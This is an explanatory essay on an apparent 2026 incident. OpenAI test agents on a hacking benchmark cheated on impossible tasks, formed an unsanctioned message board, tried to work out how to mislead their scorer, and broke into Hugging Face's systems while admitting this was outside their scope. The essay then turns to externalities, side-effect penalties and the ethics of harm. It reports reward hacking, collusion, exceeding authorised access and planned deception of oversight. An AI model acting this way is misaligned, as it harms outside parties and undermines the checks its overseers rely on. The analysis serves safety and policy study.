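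The benchmark's developers estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the named flaw doesn't provide a way to reach the flag. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. Even if only 30 per cent are impossible, models have produced correct answers to about 70 tasks that can't be done as intended, presumably by some other route.

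An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, and the agents' behaviour fits this closely. They set up a shared message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had given some of them far more time than its products allow.

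OpenAI had also switched off its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a public product. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it made up about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack.

### What training had rewarded

The research model had been learning to cheat before anyone gave it ExploitGym. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and received the reward.

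OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from the training runs behind the incident and found that both this kind of cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems had increased as training went on. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but it says that training runs are so large that some tasks are always impossible to complete as set. Each of these tasks can teach a model to look for a workaround when the intended method fails.

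Something similar happened with communication between agents. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. In May, agents that lacked the tool began leaving notes for one another in shared software, at first to ask for a missing file. Training sometimes rewarded the results, and the more serious exchanges became much more common.

The board of 8 July was a new version of this. OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 on the board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI let them examine about 1,300 records of individual agents' work.

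The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in supporting software. They then got into Hugging Face by using passwords and keys left exposed online and by exploiting weaknesses in the company's own systems.

### Two accounts of the motive

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said that they had taken solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face similarly concluded that the agents meant to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's technical report also says that the models were looking for solutions.

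Wijk and colleagues disagree. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had a universal cheat within four hours, which gave them the right flag for any task. They hesitated to use it because, from reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject any flag they hadn't earned. So they spent days looking for ways to mislead the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face chiefly to find out how the scorer worked.

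The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. An AI system sorted the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. The two motives overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might reveal either a solution or how the scorer had judged it.

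Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about a second check they expected the scorer to run. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The account from Wijk and colleagues seems better supported, because it explains why agents that could already produce the flags carried on. It also points to a different remedy. If the agents had mainly wanted answers, keeping answers off the internet would have removed most of the motive, but agents that want to get past a check may become more ambitious when they think the check is strict. The attack was less purposeful than either account may suggest. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something useful.

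### Which kinds of proxy failure fit

The failure was causal, because a flag is evidence of hacking skill only if the agent used that skill to get it. It was also adversarial in a way the boat race was not, because the agents reasoned about what the scorer would look for and tried to make that evidence misleading. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, it belongs to the environment level. John and colleagues would probably call it both open and closed, since the benchmark included impossible tasks from the start and the agents' cheating then made the score a worse measure.

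Some of the behaviour is hard to explain as score-seeking. Agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then agreed to end its run early, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help the others, even if that score could fall no further. The training in collaboration may partly explain this behaviour.

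A more accurate scorer might not have protected Hugging Face. The agents imagined a check that would have tracked V better than the real one did, and their belief in it was the main reason for the attack. Whatever else the scorer measured, it did not count damage to anyone outside the test. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, Hugging Face's security was an attribute that the proxy left out, and the agents gave it up for a small chance of a higher score.

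### What the agents wrote about their limits

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the test.

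Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for permission. It obeyed when the agent that had found the first way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security.

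Across all the records, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it. Others reported problems to the message board instead.

The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so this evidence may make the agents' conduct look better than it was.

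### Who was harmed

| Who | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran commands on 41 of its production data workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Its customers | Opened five datasets that appear to be linked to hacking benchmarks, and copied some private data into public datasets |
| Its account holders | Posted 14 users' exposed credentials on the message board and used some of them |
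| Users of other services | Entered four accounts on four services, using one as a relay and one for storage |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials". The company found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that users host there). When it wrote this, the company did not yet know who the intruder was and was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

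The damage to data was therefore fairly small for such a deep intrusion, but Hugging Face still had to pay for the response. It rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which took time even for people whose accounts the agents never accessed.

Hugging Face's first attempt to analyse the attack failed because commercial AI models refused to process the attack logs, as their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. OpenAI had removed such safeguards from the attacking models, so they hindered only the victim. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an open model on its own machines.

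The account holders, who are easy to overlook, had carelessly left their credentials exposed, but that didn't make them participants in OpenAI's test. The agents also launched much of the attack from a computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company whose own platform was not breached. Some of these people may have lost nothing they would notice, and whether an intrusion without loss still harms them is a separate question.

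The intrusion also had some benefits, as Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used and OpenAI reported the flaws in the supporting software to its maker. But OpenAI had chosen to run the test and stood to learn from it, while much of the harm fell on others who had no say in how well OpenAI contained its agents.

### Was it a rare accident?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. It reports that a model's tendency to compromise outside systems can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products.

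The three ingredients were less unusual than this suggests. The training was meant to encourage persistence and collaboration, and impossible tasks were a known by-product of its scale. There had also been warnings. Agents had used a message board and reached the internet in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. Agents overloaded the shared software on 4 July, and OpenAI paused its hacking tests for repairs and resumed them on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

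An event that is rare for each agent can also be likely across a whole test. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 finds a way out and shares it. With 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 95 per cent, and one is enough if the rest join in. If the rate per agent fell 100-fold, the chance would drop to about 3 per cent per test, but over 100 such tests it would again be about 95 per cent.

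The 100-fold figure also comes from preliminary experiments, and it describes the settings used in OpenAI's products. The intrusion happened during a test that deliberately left out those settings. The figure is fair evidence that customers face a much lower risk, but Hugging Face's safety depended on how OpenAI ran its internal tests.

Other laboratories' experience also suggests that such incidents are not rare. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes OpenAI's statement that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security firm,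 were separate from its own, which would make them further cases.

METR had documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total includes much milder misbehaviour, such as faking results, and it cannot be converted into a rate because the number of agents running is unknown. Agents from at least two leading developers attacked outsiders during tests, so the general problem was not limited to one model or one benchmark, though OpenAI may be right that this exact chain of events was unlikely.

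### The European Commission's response

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. It had judged that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews.

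As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that formal investigations could open in December or January. A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Developers remove safeguards during this kind of test, so a model may be most dangerous to outsiders at that stage. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act would give developers no incentive to prevent that harm. In the United States, Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the federal law against computer hacking.

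The prospect of penalties could also give developers a reason to disclose less, and regulators learned much of what they know from the companies' own disclosures. Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. They acknowledge that this worry affected how they drafted and edited their own report, though they stand by its conclusions. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones.

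## Counting third parties in a welfare sum

Whether an activity does more good than harm depends on whose gains and losses one adds up. OpenAI stood to learn from its July test, for instance, while Hugging Face and its users bore much of the cost. One common way to compare gains with losses is a **welfare sum**:

W = Σ *w*ᵢ *u*ᵢ

For each person *i*, *u*ᵢ is how much the activity raises or lowers that person's well-being, and *w*ᵢ is the weight that person gets. The sum covers a stated set of people, and leaving someone out of that set has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero.

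Suppose an AI service benefits its user by 10 and the firm that sells it by 5, while 300 bystanders lose 0.1 each. If everyone counted has a weight of 1, the welfare sum is 15 when it includes only the user and the firm, but −15 when it also includes the bystanders.

| Who is in the sum | Welfare sum |
|---|---|
| The user and the firm | 10 + 5 = +15 |
| Everyone | 15 − 30 = −15 |
| Everyone, but the data show only a tenth of the bystanders' loss | 15 − 3 = +12 |

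The difference between +15 and −15 is a disagreement about the goal, V. Better measurement can't settle it, because each sum is correct for the people it covers. The sum changes from −15 to +12 when the analyst means to count everybody but the data miss nine-tenths of the bystanders' loss. This is a failure of measurement, so measured welfare is itself a proxy. Small losses spread over many people are easy to miss, and a survey that recorded only losses of 1 or more would find none of the bystanders' losses.

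Optimising measured welfare makes the error worse. Suppose a new version of the service gives the user 1 more but raises each bystander's loss from 0.1 to 0.12. Measured welfare rises from 12 to 12.4, because the data include only 3.6 of the bystanders' total loss of 36. True welfare falls from −15 to −20. With data like these, an optimiser will impose up to almost 10 units of harm on the bystanders for 1 unit of gain elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the same pattern for neglected attributes rather than neglected people.

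### Taxes, bargaining and liability

Economists call the bystanders' loss an **externality**, a harm or benefit to third parties that doesn't affect the choices of whoever causes it. The classic remedies give the firm a reason to take the loss into account, and each works only under certain conditions.

To compare the firm's gain with the bystanders' loss, let one unit of welfare be £1. Suppose the firm could prevent the whole loss with a £4 filter. The filter is worth buying because it would save the bystanders £30. But a firm that considers only its own profit won't buy it, since its gain would fall from £5 to £1.

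In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm. A tax of £30 on the unfiltered service makes the filter the cheaper choice, so the firm buys it, and the sum over everyone becomes 10 + 1 = +11.

For this to work, the government has to know how large the harm is. If its data show only a tenth of the loss, it will set the tax at £3, and the firm will pay that instead of £4 for the filter. The bystanders will keep losing £30. The government also has to tax the harm itself. A tax on each customer would give the firm no reason to buy a filter, since its tax bill would be the same with or without one.

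Ronald Coase, a British economist, argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties could solve the problem themselves if bargaining cost nothing and the law made clear who had which rights. If the bystanders have a right not to suffer the loss, the firm will buy the filter. If the firm has a right to impose the loss, the bystanders can pay it a little over £4 to install the filter, or about 1.4p each to avoid losing 10p each. The firm installs the filter in both cases, but a different party pays for it.

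In practice, 300 strangers would have to discover the cause of their loss, find one another and agree on what each should pay, and each would do best to let the others pay. They stand to save £26 between them after the cost of the filter, so if bargaining costs each of them more than about 9p in time and trouble, they are better off putting up with the harm. Because bargaining is costly, as Coase himself stressed, it matters a great deal who has the rights.

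Under liability, a court makes the firm pay after the harm has happened, so nobody has to estimate it in advance. But this only works if the victim knows who caused the loss, can prove it and finds it worth suing, and if the firm can pay. A loss of 10p isn't worth suing over alone, though 300 people might sue together.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this reasoning to AI companies. Buyers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, so the market gives a company some reason to protect its customers, but much less reason to protect anyone else. The paper's example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. A crash could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in which car the owner bought.

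Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to third parties. They think AI makes the problem harder because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and it was still unclear who should be liable when an autonomous system injures a member of the public. Competition may make things worse if a company that takes time over safety loses the advantage of being first. They present this as a pessimistic scenario, since being first isn't always an advantage and many people at AI companies care about more than profit.

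### Attacks from other people's machines

Computer security has a well-known externality of this kind. Attackers often take over thousands of ordinary computers and use them to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The owners of the infected computers may notice nothing, and they don't pay for the damage. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson remarked that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer but would be unlikely to pay $1 to stop it from attacking someone else's.

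Suppose 10,000 infected machines cost an online shop $100,000, and each owner could clean up their machine for $1. Cleaning up every machine would cost $10,000, a tenth of the damage, but no owner gains by spending the dollar. The shop can't realistically bargain with 10,000 strangers, and paying a few of them would achieve almost nothing, because the other machines could carry on the attack. Suing wouldn't help either, because each owner's share of the damage is only $10.

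Anderson took up a suggestion by the American economist Hal Varian that network operators should bear the cost of attacks launched from their networks. Operators are few and easy to find, and they can supply protection to their customers or press them to install it. This approach places liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else is more to blame.

Anderson also had some evidence that it matters who is liable. When customers in the United States disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank generally had to refund them unless it could prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered more fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks. The comparison covers only a few countries, which also differed in other ways, but it fits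 the theory well.

### People whom the objective leaves out

Making a measure harder to game can also shift burdens onto other people. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2019) studies this in programs that sort people into categories, such as good and bad credit risks.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true credit score is at least 600. Anyone can raise their score by up to 20 points, at £1 a point, without becoming more likely to repay. If the bank accepts everyone who scores 600, people with true scores from 580 to 599 will pay to get in, and some of them will default. If the bank raises the threshold to 620, only people with a true score of at least 600 can reach it. The bank now makes the right decision about everyone, but an applicant with a true score of 600 has to waste £20 to get the loan.

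Milli and colleagues use "social burden" to mean the average cost to deserving applicants. They prove that, in their model, the social burden tends to rise when an institution gains by guarding against gaming. A case study with American credit scores illustrates that this burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group.

The bank's objective leaves out the applicants' costs, though the applicants aren't strictly third parties, since they chose to apply. The stricter threshold might still come out better in a sum over everyone, if the bad loans it prevents would cost more than the applicants waste, but the bank has no reason to check this.

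Other services harm people who never use them. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, give the examples of routing apps such as Waze, which can worsen congestion for all drivers, and Airbnb, which can change the rents in a neighbourhood and who lives there. They write B for the true benefit to everyone affected and B̂ for the benefit as the provider understands it. Even a well-meaning provider can only optimise B̂. If *θ** is the system it then chooses, and *θ*° is the one it would choose if it knew B, the externality is

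ΔB = B(*θ**) − B(*θ*°).

If the provider knows its users' needs but nobody else's, ΔB will probably be negative. Kulynych and colleagues show that, for one class of benefit functions, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in B̂ when the error is small, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

The paper proposes protective optimisation technologies (POTs), which are tools that affected people can use to change a system's behaviour from outside, without the provider's help. One case study covers congestion from routing apps, and another covers loan applicants. For example, a town might slow traffic on its side streets until the app stops sending drivers through them. In effect, the residents game the app's proxy to protect themselves. This may only move the traffic to the next town, whose residents weren't counted in the first town's objective either.

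### What two economic models count as welfare

Two economic models from late 2026 ask whether markets will make AI safe enough, and they define welfare differently.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. Such accidents cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation, and both they and the provider can reduce them by collecting safety data. The cost of accidents that more data could prevent, per unit sold, is

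*b*/*n*^*β*,

where *n* is the effective amount of safety data, *b* sets how costly accidents are to the agency, and *β* is how quickly more data helps. Security economists proposed a formula of the same form in 2002 for the risk of a break-in.

An agency that invests at all will choose an *n* proportional to *b*^(1/(1+*β*)). So if *β* is 1 and fines make up all of *b*, a regulator who quadruples the fines will double the safety data and halve the number of preventable accidents.

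Tsoy defines market welfare as industry profit plus what customers gain from their purchases. This sum excludes harm to customers from accidents and all effects on people who aren't customers. For the service with 300 bystanders, it would be +15.

By this standard, the provider may spend too little on safety, because the agencies' fees don't pay it for the full benefit. The agencies may spend too much, because safety lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. With *m* agencies, their spending exceeds the best level for market welfare if

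*γ*²(*m* − 1) + *γ* > 2,

where *γ* runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. If *γ* is 0.8, three agencies are enough, and if it is 0.5, it takes eight.

The conclusion that firms can overspend on safety depends on leaving out the victims. When Tsoy adds the harm to customers in an appendix, the best level of safety can rise or fall. It can fall because safety data also make the product cheaper to supply, so the agencies sell more of it, and some accidents happen however much data they have. Losses to third parties still affect the firms only if a court or regulator turns them into a cost.

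In the model, if a regulator moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. This fits Coase's argument well, because the parties are few and can bargain easily, which bystanders usually can't. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, uses a wider sum. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent cares partly about the firm's profit and partly about a proxy score, which it can raise by diverting capacity from useful work, for example to pass tests without writing the software the firm needs. The more capacity the agents divert in total, *X*, the likelier it is that a common loss will destroy part of everyone's income. Its probability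 is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*ξX*),

where *ξ* sets how dangerous diversion is. Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of such harm to outsiders.

Markets partly restrain diversion. When agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, so the capacity still doing useful work becomes more profitable at the margin, which gives agents a reason to divert less. But a higher chance of a common loss weakens this restraint, because the loss would reduce profits but not the proxy score. In one numerical example, the economy can settle with agents diverting about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do.

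Welfare here is the utility of a typical household that owns the firms, does the work and suffers the common loss. The agents' proxy scores don't count towards it. This measure pools everyone together, so it would include the loss of 30 in the earlier example but would not show that the loss fell on 300 people who gained nothing.

Each firm treats *q* as fixed because its own effect on the risk is tiny. Firms therefore install too much AI capacity, as long as diversion doesn't reinforce itself too strongly. In one example, firms choose a capacity of 1, when the best level is about 0.86. Pinter also finds that shifting a little spending from capacity to checking the agents' work would raise welfare.

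A Pigouvian tax on excess AI capacity can do harm if it falls on the wrong firms. In a two-sector example, a small charge on AI capacity in the first sector raises welfare, while the same charge in the second lowers it by about a quarter as much. The second charge does harm because extra capacity in that sector makes the first sector's product relatively scarce and therefore more valuable, which draws the first sector's agents back to useful work. Charging both sectors raises welfare, but by less than charging only the first.

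These figures illustrate the theory and don't estimate real risks. To get plausible values, Pinter collected twelve assessments from language models. The central assessments implied that agents would divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity, and that the chance of a common loss was between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. A survey of language models is weak evidence for either range.

### Penalties for side effects

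Taxes and liability change a firm's incentives. Designers can similarly change an AI agent's reward to reflect its effects on others.

One approach ignores welfare and penalises change. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives

*r* − *β* *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures how far the world has changed for the worse, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

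*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0).

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. In the simplest version, R(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. Suppose an agent could have reached all ten states of a small world, but pushes a box into a corner and permanently puts four of them out of reach. The penalty is then 0.4*β*.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. In one gridworld (a simple simulated world made of squares), a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. The penalty doesn't count the person's loss of a meal. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because nobody can restore that state once the person has eaten it.

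The agent leaves the sushi alone if the baseline is what would have happened if it had never acted. But with this baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

An agent driving a car on a winding road would still not be penalised for spilling coffee in it, because the car would have crashed if the agent had done nothing. The exact method must also work out whether the agent can reach every state from every other, which is impractical outside toy worlds.

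Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation. It penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designers pick some extra reward functions, which can be random, and the agent receives

*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅).

Here Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how much of reward *i* the agent could earn after taking action *a* in state *s*, ∅ means doing nothing, and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. The penalty also applies when the agent becomes more able to earn these rewards, so that it has less reason to avoid correction by its designers. Turner and colleagues found that five random reward functions were enough to stop an agent from causing side effects, even though none of them described what to avoid.

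The simplest version of the method fails in a gridworld where the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. This version compares disabling the switch immediately with idling for one step. After one idle step the agent still has time to disable the switch, so disabling it immediately seems to change almost nothing. If one of the extra rewards gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, then with the experiment's settings, disabling the switch adds only 1 to the total change before scaling, whereas a comparison with being shut down would add 250. The agent therefore disables the switch. Simulating several steps ahead can correct this, but requires a good model of the world.

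Both penalties depend on what the agent itself could do later, which is a poor guide to what other people lose. A delivery robot that keeps a street's residents awake all night has as many options the next morning as before, so it may incur no penalty. Under attainable utility preservation, it could even incur a penalty for a change that everybody welcomes.

### Other people's welfare as part of the reward

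Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, begin from a remark by the AI researcher Dario Amodei and others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Their agent receives its own reward, multiplied by a coefficient *α*₁, while it works. When it finishes in state *s*, it also receives

*γ* Σ *α*ᵢ E[Fᵢ(*s*)].

Fᵢ(*s*) is the total reward that agent *i* can earn from then on, and E averages over the possibilities, since the designers may not know what *i* wants. The discount factor *γ* reduces the value of later rewards. This is a welfare sum, with the "caring coefficient" *α*ᵢ as the weight *w*ᵢ and the expected future reward as *u*ᵢ.

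When several agents act at the same time, the considerate agent instead receives a share of the others' rewards at every step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where two agents must each build a box in a factory with only one key. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second can't finish. The researchers fixed the first agent's weight on its own reward at 1 and varied its weight on the second agent's reward.

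| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and spares the second a loss of 90, so the first agent will return it if it gives the second's welfare any weight above 1/90. A very small weight can therefore prevent a large harm if avoiding the harm takes only a small sacrifice. With a weight above 1, the first agent gives up 8 so that the second gains 8, and the total stays the same.

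In another gridworld, the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever anyone walks through it. If the owner has a weight of 0, the original problem returns and the agent walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes round. With a weight of 10, each trespass counts as a loss of 200, so the agent also spends 50 on a fence to keep another agent out, and that agent then has to take the longer path.

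Designers who don't want to add up people's prospects can reward the agent for the prospects of whoever would do worst, or penalise losses without rewarding gains. In a third gridworld, several agents want to play with a doll. A sum leads the agent to leave the doll near most of the others, while the worst-case rule leads it to shorten the walk for whoever is furthest away. An agent that avoids only losses leaves the doll where it was, since moving it would make one of the others worse off. The method leaves its designers to answer the ethical question of whether adding is the right way to combine people's interests.

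The method's main weakness is that the designers must know who could be affected and roughly what those people want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the designers have this information and don't provide a way to get it. If the designers' estimates are wrong, training will favour policies that put the harm wherever the harm is underestimated.

Knowing exactly what each agent prefers wouldn't settle how to weigh one agent's rewards against another's. If all of the second agent's rewards were divided by ten, its preferences and behaviour wouldn't change, but the weight needed to get the key back would rise from 1/90 to 1/9. The method can also give an agent a reason never to finish, if it is penalised on finishing for the state in which it leaves others.

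In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) describe an agent that estimates how well off another agent would be by calculating the rewards it would itself receive in the other's position. It therefore doesn't need to know the other agent's rewards, but the method works only to the extent that the same things are good for both. For example, a delivery robot that gains nothing from sleep would not count waking residents as a harm.

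## Harms that a welfare sum can miss

Suppose that a welfare sum includes everyone an activity affects and that the figure for each person is correct. It seems to follow that the sum takes full account of harm to third parties. The argument has three premises:

1. Every harm to a person is a loss of welfare for that person.
2. One person's loss is comparable with another's gain, so it makes sense to add them.
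3. Only the total matters in judging whether the activity is acceptable.

If all three claims are true, a third party whose loss is counted in the sum has no further complaint. Philosophers have challenged each claim, and better data can't settle these disputes.

### Wrongs without loss

In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein (2006) imagines someone who lets himself into your home while you are out and naps in your bed. He doesn't damage the lock, he brings his own sheets, and he leaves no trace. You never find out and are no worse off, yet he has plainly wronged you.

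Ripstein was arguing against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. If the nap harms nobody, that principle can't explain why the law may forbid it. Ripstein would replace the harm principle with a principle of sovereignty, under which, roughly, you are entitled to decide what happens to your body and your property, and the napper wrongs you by making that decision himself.

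The digital counterpart is an intruder who reads someone's private files, changes nothing, tells nobody and never uses what he learns. The owner's welfare stays the same, and if the intruder enjoys the reading, the welfare sum goes up. Few real cases fit this description exactly, because victims often find out and then have to replace passwords and wonder what the intruder kept. But some of the people whose accounts were exposed in the Hugging Face intrusion may have been in nearly this position.

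The law has long recognised wrongs of this kind. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reprints part of an 1835 North Carolina case in which a man walked onto someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it without cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this wasn't trespass. The appeal court disagreed, holding that every unauthorised entry is a trespass and that the damage affects only how much the owner can recover. The court added that the law infers some damage from any entry, even if it is only trodden grass, so even these judges were reluctant to recognise a wrong without a loss.

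Courts have been less willing to help when nothing tangible crosses the boundary. *Property and Projection* describes two American cases in which owners objected to people projecting images onto their buildings. Both owners lost because light is intangible and had done the buildings no economic harm. Reading files is intangible too, but Britain made unauthorised access to a computer an offence in 1990, even if the intruder changes nothing.

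A defender of the first premise can reply that the owner did lose something. Most people don't want anyone to enter their home or read their files without permission. On one common theory, a person's welfare consists in getting what they want, whether or not they know they got it. The nap frustrates the owner's wish, so a complete welfare sum would include that loss.

This reply needs a limit, because people want many things that have little to do with their own lives. You might hope that a stranger you met on a train recovers from an illness. If she does and you never hear of it, your own life is hardly better. Your welfare more plausibly depends on whether your wishes about your own home or files are met.

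Even with that limit, a frustrated wish seems to explain the wrong poorly. Someone who turns down a marriage proposal may frustrate a far stronger wish about the suitor's own life without wronging anyone. The homeowner was entitled to decide whether to allow the nap, but the suitor wasn't entitled to decide the other person's answer. The reply also gives the wrong result when the napper is very tired and the owner cares only slightly, because the sum then favours the nap.

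It seems simpler to accept that some wrongs involve no loss. One can still reserve "harm" for losses of welfare, which makes the nap a harmless wrong and preserves the first premise. But this weakens the conclusion, because a sum that included every harm to third parties would still miss some of the wrongs done to them.

### Worse off than what?

Whether someone has lost anything depends on what their situation is compared with. On the counterfactual account, an act harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would have been without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls this the most widely accepted definition. A welfare sum normally uses the same comparison to measure each person's gain or loss.

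An alternative is to compare your situation after the act with your situation before it. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) discusses harm in this sense as "historical worsening". Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, gives a case that poses a problem for the simplest version. A malicious doctor gives a patient a drug that prolongs a fever. The patient is no worse off than a moment earlier, so under a before-and-after comparison the doctor has not harmed them. Under the counterfactual account the doctor has, because the fever would otherwise have passed.

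Edwards then adds a second doctor, who would have poisoned the patient if the first had not acted. The patient is now better off with the fever than he would have been without it, so the fever does not count as a harm under the counterfactual account either. This is the problem of pre-emption, in which one harmful act prevents another.

Pre-emption matters for third parties because there are often many attackers or polluters. Suppose a hacker wipes a company's server a minute before another hacker would have done the same, and the company loses 12. The company would still have lost 12 without the first hacker, and the second hacker did nothing, so neither individually made the company worse off. A comparison with a world without either hacker includes the loss of 12, but it doesn't show which of them harmed the company.

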